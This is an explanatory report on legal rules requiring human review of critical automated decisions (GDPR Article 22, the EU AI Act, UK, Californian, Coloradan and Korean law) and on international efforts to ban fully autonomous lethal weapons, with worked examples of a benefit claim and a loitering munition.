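# Mandatory human review of critical AI decisions and the prohibition of fully autonomous lethal weapons: legal and practical limits

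## What do the two rules require, and what do they have in common?

Mandatory human review and a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons are two proposed limits on what people may delegate to artificial intelligence (AI). The first rule requires an organisation that uses AI for critical decisions, such as those about a person's income, health or liberty, to have someone examine the system's output, with the power to change the result. The second would require states to give up weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Some laws already require human review of certain decisions, but governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations (UN) for more than a decade without concluding a treaty. Religious leaders, UN officials and legislators have repeatedly proposed the two rules together, although the first mostly concerns offices, courts and hospitals and the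 second concerns battlefields.

### Two cases

In an invented but ordinary case, a woman applies for a disability benefit. The agency runs her application through a statistical model trained on past claims, which scores how likely her claim is to be invalid. Her score is above the agency's cut-off, so the agency sends her a refusal letter.

If the refusal letter went out automatically, no official ever considered her claim. The managers who chose the cut-off months earlier came closest to deciding it, but they were deciding for claimants in general. If an official had to approve the refusal, that official made the decision, at least formally. A person could intervene before the agency sends the letter, or later, when she appeals. She may go without money while she waits for the appeal, but if she wins, she can have the benefit restored and receive the arrears.

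To step in usefully, the official needs the claimant's file, the legal conditions for the benefit, the entries that pushed the score up, and some idea of how often the model errs for similar claimants, as well as the score itself. Suppose the model treated a missing medical form as a warning sign, when the hospital had posted the form late. The official could see that mistake only by reading the file. Such information can be hard to get. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), lists poor transparency, the difficulty of tracing a harm to its cause and the limits of human oversight among the problems with existing protections.

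The second case is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. Before launch, its users load a target profile, which describes the sensor readings that indicate a type of target, such as the outline and heat of a vehicle or the signal of a radar. Software compares the munition's sensor readings with the profile, and a match triggers the attack.

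Whoever wrote the target profile decided what kind of object would trigger a strike, and the commander who ordered the launch decided where and for how long the munition would operate. Nobody chose the specific object it hits. The commander can refuse to launch, but once the munition is in the air, a person can intervene only if the radio link holds, someone is watching, and the design allows an abort. After impact, no review can undo the strike.

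The commander would need to know what else in the area could match the profile, and whether anything might change during the flight. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in the law of armed conflict, describes such a change in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A civilian bus carries soldiers for a time, then goes back to carrying only civilians before the strike. Its outline and heat may be the same as before, and a profile based on those does not include how the bus is being used. This is less of a problem with a tank or a warship because it is what lawyers call a military objective by nature, whereas the bus was one only through its temporary use.

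The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says armed forces already use weapons of this general kind against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. The ICRC also sees those constraints loosening. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed use of a fully autonomous weapon directly against people.

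### The terms

Human review means that a person examines an AI system's output and has the power to change the result, before or after it takes effect. A clerk who may read a benefit file but not change the outcome is not reviewing it in this sense. An override is the use of that power to reject, change or stop what the system proposes or does.

Engineers and lawyers also distinguish between a human in the loop, who must approve an action before it happens, and a human on the loop, who can stop a system that acts without waiting for approval. Inattention therefore delays a refusal that an official in the loop must approve, but it lets a strike go ahead when the operator is on the loop.

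| | Benefit claim | Circling munition |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | No refusal goes out until an official approves it | No strike takes place until an operator approves the target |
| Human on the loop | Refusals go out automatically, and an official can halt them | Strikes follow from a match unless an operator aborts |
| Review after the effect | An appeal can restore the benefit | An inquiry can assign fault but cannot undo the strike |

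The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A person activates it, but information from its sensors then triggers the strike, and the user does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the force will be applied. The definition depends on whether the user chooses the specific target, not on how advanced the software is, so a fairly simple device can meet it. UN diplomats use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and have negotiated their own characterisation of them.

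A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions to a person, who formally decides. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists such systems separately from autonomous weapons. A ban on autonomous weapons does not cover a program that draws up a list of targets for an officer to approve, because the officer's approval counts as human intervention. An officer who approves each entry after a few seconds' glance complies with the ban, but the machine's proposals go through much as they would have without the officer. This is a practical risk because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The effect of a weapons ban therefore depends partly on the quality of human review, which is also the problem with the first rule.

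### The law of armed conflict and the UN forum

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already governs both kinds of military system, and three of its duties recur throughout the debate. Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military.

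The duty of precautions, written long before AI, comes close to a rule of human review because it requires attackers to check the facts and stop if they have changed. Proportionality is harder to reduce to a sensor match, since the commander must weigh two unlike things, expected civilian harm and military advantage, and either can change within minutes. None of the three rules mentions autonomy. They bind states and the people who fight for them, so a commander who launches the circling munition must comply with them at launch, for a target that nobody has yet identified. The main legal dispute about these weapons is whether and when a commander can do that.

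The states' main forum for that dispute is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the intergovernmental discussions on autonomous weapons began more than a decade ago. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has conducted them since 2017, most recently under a mandate for 2024 to 2026 that led up to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026.

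### One premise, two kinds of rule

Both rules assume that every decision needs a person who knows enough to judge it, has the power to change it, and answers for it afterwards. The arrangement fails if any of these is missing. An official who signs refusals on the basis of the score can change the decision but doesn't know enough to judge it. An engineer may know that the model misreads late forms but have no influence on the decision because nobody consults them. If the agency tells a claimant "the computer refused you", she has no one to hold to account.

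Supporters give two independent reasons for wanting such a person. The practical reason is that people can notice facts outside the data, like the late form or the bus that has changed its use. This argument is weaker where a machine makes fewer mistakes than the people who check it, and compulsory review could even add errors there. The other reason concerns answerability and respect for the person affected, and it applies however accurate the machine is. Pope Leo XIV relies largely on this second reason in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a formal letter on Catholic teaching. He argues that moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person, which no calculation supplies. This is his reply to the suggestion that "artificial moral agents" might tell right from wrong more consistently than people do. His argument will not persuade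 someone who thinks the victims of a strike care mainly about how many die. Test results alone will not settle that disagreement, because it is about values.

The two rules apply the premise differently. Human review adds a procedure to a system that remains lawful. The agency may keep its model, provided that a suitable person examines the refusals. A prohibition rules out a class of weapons or uses, however good the procedures around them. This rule is harsher partly because a wrongful killing cannot be repaired, whereas a late review can repair much of the damage from a wrong refusal (see the last row of the table).

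The two rules can also be evaded in different ways. An organisation can satisfy a review rule on paper with a reviewer who approves everything, while a state can escape a prohibition by disputing its definitions, for example by claiming that an operator with an abort button amounts to human control. The effect of a prohibition therefore depends heavily on how it defines the weapons it bans, and the leading proposals define them differently.

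The ICRC favors a two-tier approach that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Under the text it proposed to the expert group in August 2026, states would prohibit the development and use of systems that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. (The phrase follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines.) The ICRC also backs a prohibition on systems whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires, and it would restrict the remaining systems to targets that are military objectives by nature.

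Whether the circling munition was lawful would depend on its target profile and its predictability. With a profile for military radars, it could remain lawful under restrictions. A profile for buses would fall outside the permitted uses even if a bus was carrying troops, and a munition with a profile for human beings would be banned regardless of who was in the area. The ICRC supports this ban by arguing that it can hardly picture a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not create a serious risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It adds that police forces, armed groups and criminals could also acquire the weapons.

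### Who has asked for both

Pope Leo XIV has made the most prominent religious call for both rules. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, which he signed on 15 May 2026, he warns that institutions may fully delegate decisions on employment, credit and access to public services to automated systems, and he objects to systems that exclude people without the possibility of appeal. He calls for accountability, meaning that it must be possible to identify who has to justify a decision, monitor it and repair the harm. He is stricter on war, holding that people must not entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. He also wants investigators to be able to reconstruct how any system used in war reached its result. The encyclical's passage on weapons calls for a shared international framework but does not spell out a treaty ban.

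He supplied that on 30 October 2026, in an address to a meeting of the Pontifical Academy for Life that the Vatican published as *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*. He told the participants that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human oversight. He said that a person risks becoming a mere item of data in lists of suspects and border-control databases, and in the same paragraph he encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. The address gives a principle for civilian decisions but does not specify who should review what.

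The closest secular counterpart came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres in July 2026, in remarks at the opening of a UN conference on AI governance, published as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He asked that in every high-stakes decision in justice, healthcare and policing, "machines can inform, but humans must decide — and answer". He also said that international law must ban what he called killer robots, machines that select a target and take a life without human control and judgement. He defines these weapons by the absence of human control, whereas the ICRC's main addition depends on the target. A munition that hunts people while an operator supervises would therefore be banned under the ICRC's wording, but might escape the ban under his if the supervision is good enough to count as control.

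A month later Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, issued a joint appeal on weapons alone. They sought bans and restrictions but not a blanket ban, according to the Associated Press's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). Silverman's *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (2026) quotes their warning that the world is close to a moral red line, "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". After the review conference, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a 3 December post on its law and policy blog, again argued for a specific prohibition on weapons that target people.

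The European Parliament had already combined the two rules in a January 2021 resolution, adopted by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. According to Parliament's summary, *Artificial intelligence*, members wanted meaningful human control over both civil and military AI, so that a person can at all times correct, halt or disable a system that behaves unexpectedly or comes under attack. They wanted the responsible person to be identifiable, and they said AI must not replace judges in making final decisions. They also called for a ban on killer robots, but added that autonomous weapons should be lawful only as a last resort and under strict human control. These two demands are consistent only if "killer robots" means weapons without such control. The resolution was a political statement and did not bind any government.

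Support for human control does not always extend to the weapons ban. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), signed by more than 900 people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon, calls for people to have the "authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe, and override AI systems", which is a fair description of what a reviewer needs. The declaration opposes AI systems that can control weapons of mass destruction, but it does not call for a ban on autonomous weapons as such.

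People who want both rules have to pursue them in different forums. Guterres noted that the conference he was addressing dealt with civilian AI, but he also raised autonomous weapons there. The CCW's experts have no mandate over benefit claims, bank loans or hospital software.

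## Which decisions does the law require a person to review?

None of the main laws on AI and personal data requires a person to check every critical decision a machine makes. Most give someone who has lost out a right to ask for human review afterwards, but only if the decision meets certain conditions. Under European data protection law, the main condition is that no person took part in the decision. The EU's AI Act applies according to what a system is for, and Colorado's new statute according to how much the system's output affected the result. The same decision can therefore carry a right to review in one place but not in another.

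### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or duties, as the refusal of a benefit does. A decision that doesn't change a person's legal position is also covered if it matters about as much to them. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

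An organisation may still let a machine decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. If the decision is based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, a machine may decide alone only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

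Article 22 therefore requires a person to take part before a decision is final, unless an exception applies. Under an exception, the machine's decision can take effect at once, and a person reviews it only if someone asks.

Suppose the agency in the disability case sent its refusal letters automatically. Unless the claimant had explicitly consented, the agency would need a statute that allowed it to automate refusals. Because her file contains health data, the statute would also have to serve a substantial public interest and protect her rights. Without her consent or such a statute, the letter would be unlawful even if the model scored her correctly.

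### When a score counts as a decision

The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole. One company can calculate a score and sell it to another, which then makes the formal decision. The first can say that it decides nothing, and the second can say that its decisions aren't solely automated because its staff are involved.

The leading case on this arrangement is *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21), which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in 2023. Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that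 its business customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

The CJEU held that Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect.

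On the first condition, the judges noted that the GDPR does not define "decision" and that its preamble uses the word broadly enough to include a "measure". They concluded that calculating the probability that someone will repay can itself be a decision. The second condition was easily met, because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, and the Wiesbaden court had described the score as automated.

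The third condition depended on how banks used the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused almost every loan applicant whose score was too low. A score with that much influence significantly affects the applicant, regardless of who signs the refusal. The judges therefore held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly".

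The judges tested this reading against the purpose of the rule. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA. OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because it would not be the decision-maker, and the bank could not give her one, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

The judgment also settled that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation breaks it by making a forbidden decision, whether or not the person affected objects. Scoring of this kind is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, and a national law that authorises it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the result. The judges left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the German statute on scoring was a valid authorisation, which that court seriously doubted, and did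 not rule on whether SCHUFA had acted unlawfully.

It is less certain how far the ruling extends. "Draws strongly" has no numerical threshold, and this case was easy because the judges found that low scores led to refusal in almost all cases. It would be harder to say whether the ruling covers a bank that refuses half of its low-scoring applicants after reading their files. The judges also stressed that three parties were involved, whereas the benefits agency runs its own model. Their reasoning suggests that the agency's score could also be a decision if officials nearly always follow it, but that would extend the ruling to a situation the judges did not rule on.

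### The right to an explanation

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. The CJEU took up this problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (27 February 2025), describes how a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information indicating that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

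The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people in her position a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Giving her a complex formula or describing every step in the calculation would not be sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

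For the disability claimant, such an explanation might be that her score would have stayed below the cut-off if the agency had recorded her medical form as received. She would then know what to send, and the official who reconsiders her claim would have something specific to check.

Dun & Bradstreet, like SCHUFA, had relied on trade secrecy. The judges ruled that secrecy can still limit access, but that the company does not make the final decision. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case. An Austrian rule that normally excluded access whenever a trade secret was at stake was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

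### The EU AI Act's list of uses

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, takes a different approach. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and whether a stand-alone system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. Annex III to the Act lists eight areas:

- biometrics, such as remote identification by face
- safety components of critical infrastructure, including road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity
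- education, including admissions and grading
- employment, including recruitment, promotion and dismissal
- essential services, including public benefits, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

The list covers particular uses within each area, so not every program in a hospital or court is high-risk. A provider, which builds or supplies a system, can also conclude that a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk and, for example, performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people. The benefits agency's model profiles claimants by evaluating them from their personal data, so it would be high-risk.

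The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer, the organisation using the system, must assign competent people to do so. These people must supervise the system, but they do not generally have to approve each result, and the oversight requirement does not give the claimant a right to have her case decided again.

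Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover critical infrastructure systems. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human took part.

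Most of these requirements do not apply yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in products, according to *New application dates*, a notice from Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation.

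The date for Article 86 is less clear. According to another law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its original date of 2 August 2026 may still stand. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed, so a deployer asked for an explanation in 2026 could answer that no system on the list legally counts as high-risk yet.

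The European Commission also proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR in a separate Digital Omnibus bill in November 2025. At present, a company that relies on the contract exception must show that the automated decision is "necessary", and critics can argue that it isn't if an employee could have made it. The proposal would have allowed automation even where a person could make the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the new wording moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

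Member states' governments also seem to have had doubts. On 20 February, their negotiators received a new draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that this text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The draft was a negotiating position, and Article 22 keeps its present wording unless the Council and the European Parliament both adopt a change.

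### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22. The new provisions, which took effect in February 2026, reverse the default for most significant decisions, so an organisation may now automate them if it provides safeguards. It must inform the person about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.

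British law still prohibits automated decisions that use sensitive data, with some exceptions. A British bank can automate a loan refusal more freely than a German one, but a British agency that decides disability claims from medical records must still follow the stricter rules.

The Act also defines a solely automated decision more fully than the GDPR does. It is a decision with no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. An official's signature alone should not take a decision outside the rules. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, which gives them considerable influence over the scope of the right.

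### California and Colorado

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22, but rules in two states apply from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares them in *A view from DC*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

California's regulations apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy act. A company is covered if its annual revenue is above roughly $28 million, if it processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or if it earns more than half its revenue by selling or sharing such information. The rules cover "significant decisions" to provide or deny finance, housing, education, employment or healthcare, but not decisions about government benefits.

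The technology must also replace or substantially replace human decision-making, which means that the business decides without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they can interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and change the decision. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* traces this narrow scope to revisions in May 2025, after broad criticism of an earlier draft.

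Where the rules apply, a business must either let consumers opt out of the automated process or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Consumers who opt out get a human decision from the start, before any harm occurs, which few other laws provide. Exceptions include some tools that only assess an applicant's ability to perform in a job or course and do so without unlawful discrimination.

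Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, but the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to start. The 2024 act will therefore never take effect (Morrison Foerster, *Colorado Hits Reset*, 2026).

The new statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies when a system's output "materially influences" a consequential decision, whether or not a person is involved. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people or recommending a result. The statute covers the same five fields as California's rules, plus insurance and essential government services, including public benefits.

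After an adverse outcome, the deployer has thirty days to explain in plain language the decision and the system's role in it. The person can then ask the deployer to correct wrong data and to provide "meaningful human review", which the deployer must offer only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender that refuses thousands of small loans a day might use that qualification to argue that reviewing each refusal would cost more than the loans are worth.

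The exemptions are also wide. The review right does not apply to most decisions by healthcare bodies covered by the federal medical privacy law, except those about employment. Insurers already subject to a Colorado rule on algorithms are treated as compliant in their insurance business. The statute also exempts fraud-prevention technologies, and the benefits agency might try to use that exemption by describing its score for invalid claims as a fraud control. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the US privacy advocacy group EPIC criticises the exemption of many likely users of these systems and adds that individuals cannot sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce it.

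The details were still unsettled in the autumn. The attorney general must adopt rules on human review by 1 January 2027, and his department issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department had offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

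### South Korea

South Korea has both kinds of rule. Like the EU's AI Act, its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, lists sensitive uses. It applies special duties to "high-impact" AI, which can significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in fields such as healthcare, energy, hiring, loan screening and public services. Businesses that provide these systems must have people manage and supervise them, and must be able to explain results as far as technically feasible. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

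Since March 2024, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has let individuals ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties and, in some cases, refuse it. If they refuse, the organisation must drop the decision or have a person process the case again, unless it has a legitimate reason not to. The right to refuse does not apply if the organisation relied on consent, a contract or a specific law. The provisions do not cover automated rulings by administrative agencies, so a claimant could not use them to challenge an agency's automated refusal of benefits.

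| Law | Trigger | When a person is involved | Main exceptions | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Before the decision; under an exception, afterwards on request | Contract, authorising law, explicit consent | May 2018 |
| EU: AI Act | High-risk use on the Annex III list | Supervision during use | Minor or preparatory tasks without profiling; military and national security | 2 December 2027 |
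| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Afterwards, on request | Stricter rules for sensitive data | February 2026 |
| California: privacy regulations | Significant decision without human involvement | Before, through an opt-out, or afterwards, through an appeal | Smaller businesses; some hiring and admissions tools | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Output materially influences a consequential decision | Afterwards, on request, if commercially reasonable | Many healthcare bodies and insurers; fraud prevention | 1 January 2027 |
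| South Korea: AI Basic Act | High-impact use | Supervision during use | Defence and national security | January 2026 |

### Nominal reviewers and decisions below the threshold

Laws that apply only to solely automated decisions give organisations an incentive to add a weak human review before the decision, because this may remove a person's right to a better review afterwards. If the benefits agency automates its refusals, the claimant can demand human intervention and an explanation under the GDPR. If it has an official approve each refusal after a glance at the score, it can argue that Article 22 no longer applies and that she has neither right.

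SCHUFA makes that argument harder to sustain where one organisation's score largely determines another's decision. The British and Californian definitions address the argument by requiring real human involvement. The claimant still has to find out what the official did, and the agency holds nearly all the evidence. The GDPR helps somewhat by requiring organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance. Colorado's test avoids much of the difficulty because it covers scores that materially influence a decision, even if a person formally makes it. In such a case, Article 86 of the AI Act will also entitle the claimant to an explanation, but not to a new decision.

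Other decisions are too minor for these laws or missing from their lists. Private landlords' screening of tenants, for example, comes under the housing provisions in California and Colorado but does not appear in Annex III. It may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR if no person takes part.

Systems that sort cases can be even harder to classify. Suppose the agency's model never refuses anyone and only sends high-scoring claims to a slower queue for extra checks. The claimant might wait months for her money. Her lawyer could argue that a long delay affects her as seriously as a refusal, but the agency would call it case management. Colorado's law excludes "administrative routing" and similar routine processes, as long as they do not materially influence eligibility or access.

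Review rights that depend on a complaint also miss errors that nobody notices or wants to report. A borrower who gets a loan she cannot repay has no adverse decision to appeal at the time. A patient whom a program wrongly marks as healthy may not learn of the mistake until the disease has progressed. Finding such cases would require checking results before they take effect or routinely checking a sample of them. Article 22 requires neither when one of its exceptions applies.

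### The military exclusion

The AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion partly on the ground that member states are responsible for their own national security, and describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

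The military exclusion applies only when a system is used exclusively for military purposes. If an army lends a surveillance system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act covers that use, even if the system was built for war. The Act also covers the civilian use of a product sold for both military and civilian purposes. A defence ministry that used AI to screen applicants for ordinary office jobs would have trouble arguing that this purpose was purely military.

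The other laws also largely leave out military and national security decisions. The GDPR does not govern national security activities, and a separate EU directive covers the police, with its own restriction on solely automated decisions. South Korea exempts AI used only for national defence or security. The lists in California and Colorado include no military decisions.

The AI Act's military exclusion covers decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons. Software that ranks people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group profiles individuals much as a credit agency does, but with far graver consequences. If an army uses the software only to select targets, the Act doesn't require human oversight or an explanation to the people it identifies. Any duty to check the output must come from international humanitarian law, the army's own rules or a new treaty.

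## What makes a human review more than a formality?

The benefits agency cannot avoid Article 22 simply by paying someone to click "approve". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a note from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), reproduces the central passage of joint guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and its oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the machine's profiles without influencing the results, the decisions remain solely automated.

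That passage contains three conditions: authority, competence and access to the evidence. California's definition of human involvement, which Faegre Drinker quotes, has the same three. In practice, reviewers also need enough time and freedom from pressure to agree, or they cannot use the other three. The law firm DLA Piper lists all five in its account of human oversight.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office proposed criteria for "meaningful human involvement", the phrase in the new British statute, in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The consultation closed on 29 May 2026. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), is more practical and gives organisations many questions to work through. The authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, according to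 Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

### Five conditions and how to test them

All the main texts require that reviewers can change the result. Under the AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar (European Commission's *Article 14*). But formal permission may not be enough. The Dutch draft describes a manager who receives an automated warning about an employee and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but nobody has told the manager how to correct the entry. An auditor can look for such obstacles by asking reviewers to reverse a test case in the working software, then checking that the claimant's letter changes too.

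A competent reviewer understands both the decision and the AI system. The ICO expects reviewers to be trained to understand a system's logic, limitations and risks. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* notes that the AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, but criticises both the Act and the GDPR for neglecting the quality of oversight.

An auditor could test reviewers with the Dutch authority's questions about which inputs matter most, how often the system errs, and which groups it flags more often. A harder test is to have reviewers decide a few claims without seeing the score, because someone who can't decide a claim unaided will struggle to tell when the machine is wrong. Where no single person knows both the subject and the system, the Dutch authority suggests using a team. It also cites an Austrian court ruling that organisations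 must train and instruct reviewers so that they do not adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

Under the European guidelines and the ICO's draft, reviewers should consider the relevant data. Article 14 of the AI Act is weaker because it covers understanding and controlling the system but does not expressly give the overseer access to the claimant's file. According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers cannot consider facts that the algorithm lacks. Its examples include a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary sum look like fraud, and an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected.

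The ICO's own example of adequate involvement sets a lower standard. A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a personnel manager reviews that data before issuing a warning. The manager may not have looked at anything else. In a similar Dutch example, the assessor notices that the late worker had a dentist's appointment that day, which is information the system lacked.

An explanation of the score is no substitute for such facts. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, has warned that explanations do not necessarily help people notice when a system is unsuited to a case, and may make them rely on it too much (Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*). An auditor can check the software's logs for which documents reviewers opened before they decided. In what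 the Dutch authority calls "mystery shopping", the auditor can also plant an error that only the file reveals, such as the hospital's late form, and see who notices.

None of these texts sets a minimum time per case. The Dutch authority thinks no single figure would suit every decision, but it warns that daily quotas can leave reviewers too little time. It cites research on social media moderators who get only seconds for each post, and the researcher hesitates to call them decision-makers. An auditor could time experienced reviewers on realistic cases, without a time target, and compare the results with timestamps from ordinary working days. If a careful review takes twenty minutes and the median in the logs is ninety seconds, the agency would need to explain the difference.

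Reviewers also need to know that disagreeing with the machine won't harm them. In 2019, the ICO advised that reviewers must be confident they can override a system without penalty, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The Dutch authority cites research on Poland's public employment service, where a trainer warned staff not to correct the profiles an algorithm had given to jobseekers, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff there rarely went against the algorithm. An auditor could check whether an override requires a written justification while agreement takes one click, whether managers set targets for refusals, and what happened to the staff who disagreed most. The audit needs care, since close monitoring can also make reviewers reluctant to question a result.

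### Two people for a biometric match

The AI Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This rule also applies from December 2027.

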